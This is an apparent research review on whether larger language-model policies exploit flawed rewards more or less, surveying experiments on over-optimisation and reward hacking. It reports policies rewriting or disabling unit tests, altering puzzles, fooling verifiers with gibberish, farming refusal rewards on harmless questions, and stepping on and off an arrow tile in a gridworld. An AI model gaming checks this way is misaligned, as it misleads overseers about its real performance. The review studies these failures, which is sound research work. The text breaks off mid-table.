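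The harm was mild, though. The checkpoints with the highest training reward, which came at the end of training, scored 0.45% to 1.81% below the best panel score for each policy. All three policies were only slightly past their peaks, so the experiment is weak evidence of which size would fall furthest in a longer run.

Two runs in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* suggest that larger policies may over-optimise a proxy less. Both used Dr. GRPO and a 1-billion-parameter proxy to train a model to summarise Reddit posts. Under the same GPT-4.1 Nano judge, the win rate was 28.6% for a 1-billion-parameter policy and 87.3% for a 6.9-billion-parameter policy. The comparison was not controlled, because a different model labelled the preference data behind the smaller policy's proxy. The larger policy was also trained only once.

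### When the larger policy peaks first

The exception is *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* by Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), who trained Qwen3 policies with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to write short stories. At each step, the policy wrote two stories for a prompt, a 4-billion-parameter judge chose the better one, and the researchers trained the policy on that choice with DPO. They used Elo ratings as the gold measure, combining many pairwise comparisons by a 32-billion-parameter judge into a single scale.

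Raychev and colleagues tried two kinds of training judge. The "Thinking" judge, trained with GRPO, wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The "Answer-Only" judge gave its verdict straight away and was trained with supervised learning.

With the Thinking judge, the largest policy, at 8 billion parameters, reached the highest gold rating but also peaked earliest, at around step 130. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320, and the two smallest at about step 460, near the end of the run. The gold rating could fall steeply after the peak. In a run with a 4-billion-parameter policy, it fell from 803 to 502 between steps 320 and 460, while the judge's own rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972.

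With the Answer-Only judge, larger policies got higher gold ratings. The 8-billion-parameter policy reached its best rating at step 450, near the end of the run. Both sets of runs used the same policies and the same size of judge, so policy size alone doesn't determine when over-optimisation begins.

The Answer-Only judge may be less safe than it appears. The gold judge was also an Answer-Only model from the Qwen3 family, and the smaller judges were trained on its labels. If they share its weaknesses, a policy could exploit those without losing gold reward. Among the best-rated stories that Raychev and colleagues examined from a 4-billion-parameter policy trained with the Answer-Only judge, 94% began with the same line. They also had a different, much larger judge compare stories from the two kinds of training. The Answer-Only stories won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to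 confirm an advantage. So the larger policies' higher ratings could reflect better stories, more thorough exploitation of a shared weakness, or both.

The Thinking results don't directly contradict Gao and colleagues either, because Raychev and colleagues compare peaks by training step rather than KL divergence. An 8-billion-parameter policy that moved away from its starting point faster could peak at an earlier step but at the same KL divergence. Raychev and colleagues draw no firm conclusions from their stored KL measurements, which had been smoothed and otherwise processed in ways they could not fully reconstruct. If the larger policy did move faster, that would still be the reverse of what Gao and colleagues saw, since their larger policy moved more slowly. Raychev and colleagues also ran each condition only once, so chance may explain part of the difference in timing.

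The early peak matters to developers whatever its cause, because a stopping point chosen by testing a small policy would have been far too late for the 8-billion-parameter one.

### Why the founding results differ

One difference is what the models could do before training. Pan and colleagues' networks learned control from scratch, and many were tiny. For the proxy that rewarded speed at the merge, their trusted baseline policy had one hidden layer of four units. At that scale, a few more units can change which strategies a network is able to learn. A pretrained language model with 1.2 billion parameters can already write most of the kinds of answer that a reward model might overrate, such as a needlessly long one, so making it five times larger adds less to the range of exploits it can produce.

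The rewards also fail in different ways. Each hand-written proxy has a specific flaw, and exploiting it can take skill. For the traffic proxy, a policy has to discover that stopping a few cars speeds up many others. A learned reward model has errors scattered across the answers it never saw in training, and a policy can run into them just by drifting from its starting point. That would explain why the KL divergence at the peak hardly depended on policy size in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, while skill made such a difference in traffic control.

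The amount of optimisation may also matter. Pan and colleagues compared trained policies by their final rewards, whereas Gao and colleagues compared policies that had moved the same distance from their starting policy. The larger control networks may have over-optimised simply because they raised the proxy reward further. In Riverraid, longer training lowered the true reward without any increase in network size, which fits this explanation. Pan and colleagues did not measure distance from a starting policy, and that distance would mean little for networks that start from random behaviour.

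Finally, Gao and colleagues compared policies that differ in size by a factor of five, while the control networks differed by factors of 100 to 10,000. Comparing two sizes can't reveal a phase transition if both lie on the same side of it. The rubric experiment adds a third size but covers an equally narrow range, and Hou and colleagues cover a factor of 22 in size but don't measure over-optimisation. A sudden change at some larger size remains possible.

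The weakness of the 12-million-parameter proxy also probably does not explain why the two policies gave similar results. Even the smaller policy was 100 times the proxy's size and could perhaps exploit it fully, but the results were still similar with a 3-billion-parameter proxy, which was larger than one policy and smaller than the other.

I find the difference in rewards the most convincing explanation, because it also fits the later tests, in which larger policies mostly showed no sign of exploiting learned or model-based scorers more. But Pan and colleagues both used hand-written rewards and started from untrained networks, so their experiments can't separate the two effects. Programming tasks can separate them, because pretrained language models are trained there against hand-written tests.

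## Is there a size below which models do not find exploits?

No experiment has found a size cut-off that holds across tasks. In one programming experiment, 8% of the outputs from a model with 1.5 billion parameters were hacks, compared with 48% for a model with 7 billion. In two other experiments, models with 3 or 4 billion parameters learned to hack in most of their outputs. In one of those two, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did not learn to hack at all.

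A policy can't learn an exploit it never tries. The chance of trying one depends on the policy's size, but also on its model family, its earlier training, the difficulty of the task and the length of the run. Most experiments change several of these factors at once.

### What a policy has to try first

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen something that the policy already does now and then. If each answer has a probability $p$ of containing an exploit that works, the chance that a group of $G$ answers contains at least one is

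$$1-(1-p)^G.$$

| How often the exploit appears | Groups of 8 with at least one | Groups of 16 with at least one | Expected number in a whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 50 answers | 15% | 28% | 1,024 |
| Once in 1,000 answers | 0.8% | 1.6% | 51 |
| Once in 100,000 answers | 0.008% | 0.016% | 0.5 |

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained for 200 steps of 256 answers each, and the last column shows how often the exploit would appear in a run of that length if the policy never changed. If one answer in 50 uses the exploit, it appears about five times in the first step. If one in 100,000 does, there is a 60% chance that it never appears during the run. A run ten times as long would almost certainly include it, so a model that looks incapable of hacking may just have had too few chances to find the exploit.

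Sampling an exploit once may not be enough for the model to learn it, because GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group. In a group of eight, an exploit gets an advantage of +2.65 if the other seven answers fail, +0.77 if four of them are honestly correct, and zero if all seven are. Exploits therefore spread fastest on problems that the policy can't solve. Model size has two opposing effects here. A larger model may be more likely to find an exploit that takes skill, but it also solves more problems honestly, which reduces the exploit's advantage.

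*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested both factors by making the verifier for arithmetic problems accept wrong answers that contained a certain trigger, such as a particular word. According to Gupta and Joshi, the damage to accuracy followed the trigger's initial frequency multiplied by the advantage it brought. Accuracy ended at 0.6% when the trigger was the word "python", compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. It stalled at 64.3% when the trigger was the opening word "Certainly". The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

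The half-working trigger shows why the same exploit can increase reward for one model and not another. A trick that works half the time yields less reward than answering honestly for a policy that gets 80% of problems right, but five times as much for a policy that gets 10% right.

### Hacking from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters

The clearest evidence for a lower limit comes from Beigi and colleagues, who trained policies to write programs against an incomplete test harness. The harness had three known weaknesses, but the policies saw only the problem statements. A hack here passes most of the incomplete tests and almost none of the complete ones. At the end of training, the results by size were:

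| Policy size | Hack rate | Combined ability score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 7B | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| 14B | 0.65 | 0.78 |

The last column gives the paper's PRIME ("Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation") score, which the first section used to compare base and instruction-tuned Llama models. It is the share of a fixed set of hacked solutions on which a policy showed all three abilities it might need to exploit a verifier deliberately. Two judge models scored each ability from 0 to 5, and the policy needed at least 4 on all three.

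In the main run, with a 14-billion-parameter policy, the abilities appeared one after another:

| What appeared | What it means | Training step |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness self-assessment | The policy can tell whether a program solves the task | 27 |
| Proxy recognition | It can predict whether a limited set of tests would accept the program | 47 |
| Exploit reasoning | It can explain how a wrong program could still pass | 103 |
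| Sustained hacking | At least a quarter of its outputs are hacks in two evaluations running | 164 |

Beigi and colleagues also found signs of each ability in the policy's internal activations a few steps earlier than in its replies.

The combined score helped predict later hacking. At a score of about 0.55, sustained hacking began within 20 steps. At 0.35 it took about 40 steps, and at 0.15 more than 60. Checkpoints with a hack rate below 5% but a high combined score averaged a 37% hack rate 20 steps later. Those with a hack rate of 15% to 30% but a low score averaged 25% over the same period.

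The three abilities seem to contribute to hacking as well as predict it. When Beigi and colleagues removed the activation patterns linked to them, the hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary programming problems fell only from 61% to 59%. The policy also had more ordinary failures, so not all of the hacks were replaced by honest solutions.

The 14-billion-parameter policy produced exploits well before it could explain them, so a failure to understand the tests may not explain why the smallest model didn't hack. In one example, the 14-billion-parameter policy submitted an exploit at step 40 and described it as a proper solution. Only by step 140 did its reasoning describe the program as wrong but able to pass the tests. Across the fixed set of hacked solutions, the policy's reasoning at step 40 treated 82% as correct and recognised 11% as wrong. By step 200, it treated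 14% as correct and recognised 74% as wrong.

A policy can find an exploit by chance and start earning reward from it without understanding why it works. Understanding did come before frequent hacking, perhaps because a policy that knows why an exploit works can apply it to new problems. A small model might lack that understanding, or it might never sample the exploit at all. Beigi and colleagues don't report how often models of each size sampled an exploit at the start.

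The hack rate can also make a weak model look safer than it is. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Countdown-Code* that a model that fails every test would have a hack rate of zero, but this wouldn't show that it would resist an exploit. So when they tested their own models on standard programming problems, they counted hacks as a share of passing solutions. Beigi and colleagues count hacks as a share of all outputs and don't give the 1.5-billion-parameter model's pass rate, so the hacks behind its 8% rate could be a small or large share of its passing solutions.

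### Is it really a threshold?

Three model sizes are too few to show a threshold, though Beigi and colleagues describe the pattern as threshold-like. The hack rate rises by 40 points from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, or about 18 points per doubling in size, and by another 17 points in the doubling from 7 to 14 billion. Taken at face value, that is a steady rise, unlike the sudden changes that Pan and colleagues saw in traffic control.

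The paper lists a fourth size, 32 billion parameters, among the models trained for the size comparison, but gives no result for it. The published figures therefore don't show whether hacking keeps rising above 14 billion parameters, levels off or falls.

The comparison also seems to mix a base model with an instruction-tuned one. The paper describes all its Qwen models as instruction-tuned, but it gives the 7-billion-parameter model a combined ability score of 0.62, which elsewhere in the paper is the score of the base version. The instruction-tuned version scored 0.74. The 14-billion-parameter model is instruction-tuned and scored 0.78, so the difference in ability between two instruction-tuned models would be 0.04 instead of 0.16.

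The hack rates would probably move closer together too. Llama 3 had the lowest hack rate among the instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, at 0.48, so the instruction-tuned Qwen model's rate must have been higher. Using that model would make the rise from 7 to 14 billion parameters smaller. If the 1.5-billion-parameter model is also instruction-tuned, the rise from 1.5 to 7 billion would be larger, and the results would look more like a threshold after all. Either way, the smallest model hacked far less than the others.

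Training length is harder to rule out as an explanation. Models of every size had the same training budget, and the 14-billion-parameter policy did not reach sustained hacking until step 164. A model that learned half as fast would have reached it at about step 330, probably after training had stopped, so it would have looked like a model that doesn't hack.

Some evidence counts against this explanation. The smallest model's combined score was only 0.10 at the end of its run, and in the 14-billion-parameter run, scores below 0.1 were followed by almost no hacking soon afterward. A slightly longer run would therefore probably not have changed the result. But that forecast comes from a much larger model and covers only a short period, so it doesn't show what the smallest model would have done after several times as many steps.

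Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, show how misleading a single stopping point can be. They took two versions of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one trained to write out its reasoning before answering and one trained to answer directly. They then added a bonus to the reward for any response containing the word "absolutely". The share of responses that used the word was:

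| Training step | Answers directly | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

A study that stopped at step 40 or 70 would have found that the reasoning model was much more prone to hacking, but by step 100 the difference was gone. If the two columns had been for two model sizes, the results from the first 70 steps would have looked like a size threshold.

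The sampling condition doesn't explain why the reasoning model learned the exploit much sooner than the direct model. At the start, about 8% of the reasoning model's groups of eight would have contained the word, compared with 22% of the direct model's. Once an exploit is common enough to sample, how fast a model learns it seems to depend on something else. Perhaps reasoning lets a model plan to include the word, but Bhaskar and colleagues did not test this.

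They also compared the two versions without the planted bonus and found different kinds of exploits. Under the ordinary reward model, the direct model added more bullet points, while the reasoning model more often praised its own work and ended responses with a question meant to keep the user talking. Both models' responses grew by about the same length. A study that counted only bullet points would rank the two models in the opposite order from one that counted self-praise.

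### Small models that hack readily

Models well below 7 billion parameters can learn to hack almost completely when the exploit is easier to reach. Wu and Tang trained Phi-4-mini (4 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion) on medium and hard programming problems. The models could rewrite the function that tested their programs, though the prompt never told them to. A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing every test.

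Both models tried to rewrite the tests from the first step. This mostly failed for about ten steps, because the new tests still checked for results that the models' own programs couldn't produce. The models then went back to honest attempts, which seldom succeeded. From about step 25 they rewrote the tests again, but now the tests checked nothing. By the end of training, the hack rate was 99.9% for Phi-4-mini and 78.9% for Llama 3.2. All five runs of each model followed this sequence.

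In the first ten steps, attempts at the exploit were common but rarely worked, and only working exploits earn a reward. To meet the sampling condition, a model therefore has to sample an exploit that works. Had Wu and Tang stopped at step 20, they might have concluded that small models try to hack but can't succeed.

Wu and Tang also tested whether a shortage of honest reward drove the models back to hacking. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept finding honest solutions and never returned to hacking, but Llama 3.2 solved fewer problems and did return. They then limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, from 50 down to 10. The lower the limit, the sooner both models began to hack successfully. In this setting, a weaker model is more likely to hack because it gets less reward from honest solutions. This is the opposite of what we would expect if models below a certain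 size did not find exploits. It fits the GRPO arithmetic, in which an exploit gains most when the other responses in its group fail.

Khalifa and colleagues gave eight instruction-tuned models a similar opportunity. The task was Countdown, the number puzzle described earlier, with the puzzle in one program file and the test in another. The models could edit both files. Any output that passed the test without solving the original puzzle counted as a hack.

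With reinforcement learning alone, only two of the eight models learned to hack. They were a general-purpose Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters and a Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters specialised for programming. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters learned to solve the puzzles instead.

Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the six other models on about 15,600 solutions written by o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and repeated the reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the test, and about 1.2% of those were hacks that o4-mini had produced unprompted. In a further experiment, they fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. The hack rates for some of the models were:

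| Model | Reinforcement learning only | After fine-tuning with 1.2% hacks | After fine-tuning with 5% to 20% hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | About 60% | Not tested | 19% to about 50% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Did not learn to hack | Below 20% | About 80% |
| Qwen3 4B | Did not learn to hack | Below 20% | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Did not learn to hack | Above 80% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 8B | Did not learn to hack | Above 80% | Not tested |
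| Llama 3.1 8B | Did not learn to hack | Near zero | Not tested |

In this experiment, the apparent size limit depends on how familiar the exploit is. The middle column alone would suggest a threshold between 4 and 7 billion parameters, with one exception, but in the last column Llama 3.2 3B went from below 20% to about 80% when hacks made up a larger share of its fine-tuning data. This did not require more hacked examples in total, since 5% of 2,000 is 100, while 1.2% of 15,600 is almost 190. The larger share presumably affects how often the model tries a hack when reinforcement learning begins.

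Fine-tuning could also reduce hacking. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 hacked in about 60% of its outputs before fine-tuning, but in only 19% after fine-tuning on data in which 5% of the examples were hacks. The other 95% were honest solutions, so the model may have learned to solve puzzles that it would otherwise have cheated on.

The models also used different exploits. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which found its exploit through reinforcement learning, changed the puzzle to match a sum it could already work out. The 7-billion-parameter version, after fine-tuning, disabled the test. Khalifa and colleagues infer that the fine-tuning examples taught a particular method as well as a tendency to cheat. Changing the puzzle takes some arithmetic but little knowledge of testing, which may be why a small model could find that exploit unaided.

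### Model family and instruction tuning

In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, base models of similar size mostly behaved alike, as expected if size were the main cause of hacking. Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, all have 7 to 8 billion parameters, and their hack rates were between 0.45 and 0.50. Their combined ability scores were also close, from 0.60 to 0.65.

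Instruction tuning raised the ability score in all three families, most of all in Llama, but hacking did not rise with it. Of the three instruction-tuned models, Llama had the highest ability score and the lowest hack rate. Beigi and colleagues suggest that safety training may suppress hacking without removing the underlying ability. They did not test this, but the result shows that a model can be good at recognising and explaining exploits and still use them less than other models do.

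A low hack rate is evidence of a size limit only if the rate is low because the model can't find exploits, as was perhaps the case for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen. A model may also have a low rate because it tends not to use the exploits it could find.

*Investigating reward hacking*, by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, separates the two more directly. The group built about 750 programming problems around 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed verifier, and a secure verifier checks whether a solution is genuine. The problem descriptions contain hints, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages, from which a model could in principle work out the exploit.

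The group had trouble producing reward hacking, which it had expected to be easy. It trained Qwen3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and tried several kinds of reinforcement learning, mixes of exploits and training settings. The models were very slow to learn to hack, if they learned at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the flawed and secure verifiers' rewards grew about one-fifth as fast as the reward itself. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution, with bugs that the flawed tests missed.

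Beigi and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter policy reached a hack rate of 65%, so a model of that size can learn to hack programming tests. However, the model generations and environments differ. In Beigi and colleagues' harness, every problem had the same three weaknesses. When 26 exploit types are spread over 750 problems, an exploit that works on one problem will fail on most of the others. If the types were equally common, each would work on about 4% of problems, and a policy that tried one everywhere would seldom be rewarded. Something similar happened in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* with the trigger that worked half the time.

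EleutherAI suspects a different cause, which is that Qwen3 models don't carry a tendency to hack from one problem to the next. It tested this by fine-tuning models on 371 examples covering 13 exploit types, then giving them problems with the other 13. GPT-OSS is a family of open models from OpenAI. The results for two of the models were:

| Model | New exploits used when told to look for them | New exploits used when not told |
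|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | About 35% | About 25% |
| Qwen3 32B | About 35% | Below 5% |

The two models were equally able to find exploits, but the smaller one used them at least five times as often without being told to. This difference is more likely due to model family than to size, so measuring only unprompted hacking could wrongly suggest that hacking falls with size.

One result also suggested that small models may lack the ability to find some exploits. The fine-tuned Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters failed to find many types of exploit, and EleutherAI dropped it from further study. Its honest programs often failed on unusual inputs, but some still passed flawed tests, which inflated its score on one type of exploit. Some exploits in this collection are trivial and others are hard even for the best open programming models, so a model could be large enough to find some but too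 small to find others.

### What earlier training leaves behind

Wu and Tang chose their two small models because both came out before reinforcement learning with automatic checks became a standard part of model development. A newer model may already have learned to exploit tests, or to avoid exploiting them, so an experiment on it would measure a mixture of old and new learning. By this argument, comparing a small older model with a large recent one provides little evidence about the effect of size, and even two sizes from one recent family are comparable only if their developers trained them in the same way.

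Wu and Tang repeated their experiment on two Qwen3 models that had already been through reinforcement learning, and found hack rates of 79.0% at 4 billion parameters and 75.2% at 8 billion. Earlier reinforcement learning evidently doesn't prevent hacking in this setting. They did not test the argument by training the same model with and without earlier reinforcement learning, so the earlier training could still have changed how soon the hacking began or how far it spread.

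One of Beigi and colleagues' experiments comes closer to a test. After their 14-billion-parameter policy had begun to hack, they switched it to the complete tests. Its hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later reached 3%, while its combined ability score hardly changed. After 80 steps on the complete tests, they switched it back to the flawed ones, and it returned to sustained hacking in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

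At its lowest point, the policy's hack rate was below the 1.5-billion-parameter model's 8%. Anyone who tested it at that point without knowing its history could have concluded that it doesn't hack. A short experiment starting from there would have shown rapid hacking, while one of the same length starting from the original model would have shown almost none, even though both models are the same size.

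Even ordinary pretraining can change how a model responds to the same rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2. One came from the end of the main pretraining stage, after 3,896 billion tokens. The other was trained on 5 billion more, about 0.1% of the total, from a more selective mixture of data. They collected answers to arithmetic problems from each checkpoint and assigned them random rewards. They then trained both checkpoints on both sets of answers, with 16 runs for each combination.

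| Source of the answers | Average gain of the earlier checkpoint | Average gain of the later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later checkpoint | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

In each row, both checkpoints learned from the same answers with the same rewards, so the difference can't come from what they sampled. Starting accuracy doesn't reliably predict the outcome either. The later checkpoint did start higher, at 13.5% compared with 2.5%, but two other OLMo checkpoints both started at 3.5%, and their best runs under the same reward for correct answers reached 8.5% and 55%.

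Mao and colleagues measured gains in accuracy, not hacking. But if models of the same size can respond so differently to the same rewarded answers, they may also differ in how readily they learn a rewarded exploit. This is a second reason, along with the planted word in Bhaskar and colleagues' experiment, to think that a model must sample an exploit to learn it, but that sampling it doesn't determine how fast the model learns.

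### Can a policy be too weak to exploit its verifier?

Gupta and Joshi write in their survey that a policy too weak to produce a trigger can't exploit it. Logically, this only restates the sampling condition, and there is less evidence for it in real models than the survey's wording suggests.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on mathematics. A rule-based program checked each answer first, and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier model rechecked any answer the program rejected. The researchers used this verifier both as released and after fine-tuning it to judge answers more accurately.

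The policy hacked the fine-tuned verifier. After about 450 training iterations, the reward rose sharply while quality, as judged by the stronger GPT-4o, fell. Most of the exploits were either a single symbol or a long stretch of gibberish. The policy did not hack the original verifier, although Huang and colleagues could fool it with similar answers they wrote themselves. They hypothesize that their policy was not strong enough to exploit it, but they did not test this by varying the policy's size.

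Their own figures make the hypothesis doubtful. Near-empty answers, such as a single symbol, fooled the original verifier 23.6% of the time and the fine-tuned one 29.5%. Gibberish fooled the original verifier more often than the fine-tuned one, 20.8% compared with 10.6%. The same policy had learned to write both kinds of answer in the other run, so it could produce triggers that would often have worked. The policy was also almost five times the size of the verifier. The difference between the runs may be due to chance, if the policy happened not to sample a successful trigger often enough in one of them.

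Gupta and Joshi's other example is Llama 3.1 8B, which did not hack in *Countdown-Code* even after fine-tuning on data that included hacks, while Qwen models of about the same size did. This is evidence about model family rather than size, and the difference may not hold in other environments. Beigi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Llama, and 48% of its outputs were hacks.

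## When does scale reduce hacking, and when does it change nothing?

Scale tends to reduce hacking when larger models are better at the honest task and that skill raises the proxy reward. It changes little when an exploit is easy for models of every size and yields at least as much reward as honest work. In an experiment with questions about images, the hack rate fell by more than half between 2 and 32 billion parameters. In two simple grid games, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters both learned to exploit the reward. By contrast, larger models hacked more in the programming experiment by Beigi and colleagues.

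### Answering or refusing questions about images

Yao and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. The main training set had 415 harmless and 234 risky questions, and the test set had 239 and 81. They first fine-tuned each model with supervised learning on about 2,400 examples, mostly harmless questions with full answers, and then trained it with GRPO, sampling eight answers per question.

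They compared three proxy rewards:

- The outcome-only reward looks for refusal phrases such as "I cannot". On a risky question, a refusal earns 3 points and any other response loses 3. On a harmless question, a refusal loses 1.5 points and any other response earns 1.5.
- The answer-aware reward gives refusals and answers smaller scores and adds up to 3 points for using words from a reference answer.
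- The evidence-aware reward also pays for naming things on a list of the image's contents, and penalises words that appear in neither the list nor the reference answer.

All three also subtract 0.01 points per word. For the gold measure, a 235-billion-parameter judge saw the image, the question, its risk label and the reference answer. It labelled an output a hack if, for example, the model refused a harmless question or gave a generic reply. The hack rates after training were:

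| Policy size | Outcome-only | Answer-aware | Evidence-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked less often under every reward. Under the outcome-only reward, almost all of the drop occurred by 8 billion parameters. The two largest models differed by only two or three of the 320 test answers.

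The points in the outcome-only reward suggest why the smallest model hacked so much. The policy doesn't see the risk label, so it has to judge the risk itself. If a question has probability $p$ of being risky, a refusal earns $3p - 1.5(1-p)$ points on average, and an answer earns the negative of that. Refusing therefore scores higher whenever $p$ is above one third. Since 36% of the training questions were risky, a model that couldn't tell risky questions from harmless ones would earn the most by refusing everything. A model that can reliably recognise harmless questions earns more by answering them.

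Larger models are probably better at this, so they can earn more reward with fewer unnecessary refusals. Yao and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

### Fewer hacks but worse answers

The judge also scored each model's answers on a ten-point scale before and after reinforcement learning. Under the outcome-only reward, 54.9% of the answers from the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters, got worse. Only 18.3% were hacks, so more than a third of its answers must have got worse without counting as hacks. Its average quality fell by 0.64 points, compared with 0.98 points for the smallest model.

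The reward may explain this. It gives points for any response to a harmless question that isn't a refusal, and it subtracts points for length. A 150-word answer loses 1.5 points, which cancels the points for not refusing, while a short, vague answer keeps nearly all of its points. A model of any size can learn to write less. Better judgement about risk would reduce unnecessary refusals, but it would not give the model an incentive to write good answers.

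With the answer-aware reward, average quality rose at every size, by 0.21 points at 2 billion parameters and 0.22 at 32 billion. With the cruder reward, the largest model got worse. Judged by hack rate alone, it would still look better than the smallest model trained with the answer-aware reward, at 18.3% against 25.5%. Even when the largest model was trained with the answer-aware reward, 26.4% of its answers were worse than before training.

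The evidence-aware reward produced more hacking than the answer-aware one at every size, by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points. Yao and colleagues attribute the gap to keyword matching in the evidence-aware reward, which gives credit for just naming the right objects. When they added a judge model's evidence check to a reward for chart questions, the hack rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that the reliability of the check matters more than the amount of information in the reward. But the task changed along with the checker, so the comparison doesn't isolate the checker's effect.

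Adding questions with an unclear level of risk to the training and test sets raised the hack rate. Under the answer-aware reward, it rose by 3.3 to 5.1 points, including 3.9 points at 32 billion parameters. Under the outcome-only reward, it rose by 5.5 points at 2 billion parameters and 6.1 at 4 billion. The outcome-only reward gives 2 points for refusing an unclear question and 0.5 for answering it, so even a model that recognises these questions perfectly would score higher by refusing them all.

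Yao and colleagues also measured hacking among only the answers that earned more proxy reward than the same model's answer before reinforcement learning. Hacks were more common among these answers than among all answers for both the 2- and 32-billion-parameter models, under both the outcome-only and answer-aware rewards. They conclude that reinforcement learning created new failures. The measure only partly supports this, because it doesn't show whether the earlier answer was also a hack.

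They also trained the 2-billion-parameter model to answer questions about charts, rewarding only the format of its answers. Its reward rose to 4.7 times the starting level, but its accuracy rose to only 1.1 times. For each point of reward gained, accuracy improved by 0.172, compared with 0.724 to 0.769 under rewards that also checked the answer. This extends the earlier evidence on format rewards to questions about images, but it doesn't show how the effect changes with model size.

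These models, the judge, and the model that wrote the reference answers all belong to the Qwen family. If the judge prefers its own family's style, larger models may look better partly because they imitate that style more closely. The smallest model was also the only one whose supervised fine-tuning used 4-bit quantisation, which saves memory by storing parameters less precisely.

### The training algorithm changes the effect of size

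In a separate test, Yao and colleagues gave the models an exploit that required no skill. The exact sentence "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request" earned 5 points, whether or not the question was risky. A response with just the word "sorry" or "cannot" earned 1 point, and anything else lost 1. Long responses lost more. They trained the 2-, 4- and 8-billion-parameter models with three algorithms:

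| Algorithm | Hack rate from 2B to 8B | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48% to 53% at all three sizes | Little change |
| RLOO | 67% to 68% at all three sizes | Little change |
| DAPO | 67.2% at 2B, 48.5% at 4B, 45.5% at 8B | Large fall |

Scale appears to protect against this exploit under DAPO but to make almost no difference under GRPO or RLOO.

RLOO compares each answer's reward with the average of the other answers in its group, but doesn't divide by the standard deviation as GRPO does. If one answer in a group of eight uses the exact sentence and the other seven earn −1, the exploit's advantage is 6 under RLOO and 2.65 under GRPO. Yao and colleagues argue that GRPO's division dilutes the extreme reward, which slows the spread of the exploit. Their RLOO runs also subtracted the KL penalty from the reward itself, so the division was not the only difference.

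Neither flat result shows that size is irrelevant. At 2 billion parameters, reward rose more slowly under GRPO than under the other two algorithms, and training lasted only two passes through 500 questions, so GRPO's hack rate might have risen further in a longer run. RLOO may have brought every model close to refusing everything, which would give them similar hack rates regardless of size. Those rates would be well below 100%, because the judge doesn't count a correct refusal of a risky question as a hack. DAPO's nearly identical rate at 2 billion parameters fits this explanation.

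DAPO is a variant of GRPO. Yao and colleagues attribute its improvement with model size to its separate limits on how much an update can raise or lower an answer's probability. They suggest that only larger models can keep their outputs varied under these limits. However, their listed settings include only one limit, so the runs may not have used separate limits. They also don't mention repeat runs, which matter here because most of the improvement comes between two neighbouring sizes.

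They compare their result with Li (2026), *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, who found that the ranking of training methods by accuracy also changes with model size. Li trained Qwen2.5 models on grade-school mathematics. At 1.5 billion parameters, SimPO, a preference method, reached 38.7% accuracy, well below the 54.4% from supervised fine-tuning. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO led with 85.8%, compared with 76.4% for supervised fine-tuning.

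Much of that reversal seems to come from formatting. Li used a strict answer extractor, and reports that a flexible one would lower SimPO's score at 7 billion parameters by 4.9 points and raise supervised fine-tuning's by 3.9. That would shrink SimPO's lead from 9.4 points to about 0.6. Li has no GRPO result at 7 billion parameters, so the experiment can't show whether GRPO's ranking changes between these two sizes.

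### Two games in which size did not remove the exploit

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested the effect of model scale in simple games from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). Each game has an observed (proxy) reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden (gold) reward, which measures what the designers want. Çağatan and Zhao used GRPO to train instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on games of up to 50 moves. The models saw the grid as text and chose one move at a time, without being told the goal.

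In Boat Race, the agent should sail clockwise around a small track. Each move costs 1 point, and entering an arrow tile in the right direction earns 3. The hidden reward counts clockwise moves minus counter-clockwise ones. An agent can exploit the observed reward by stepping on and off one arrow tile. This earns 3 points every two moves, exactly as much as honest sailing, because every second tile on the track has an arrow. Over 50 moves, the results are:

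| Behaviour | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect laps | 25 | 50 |
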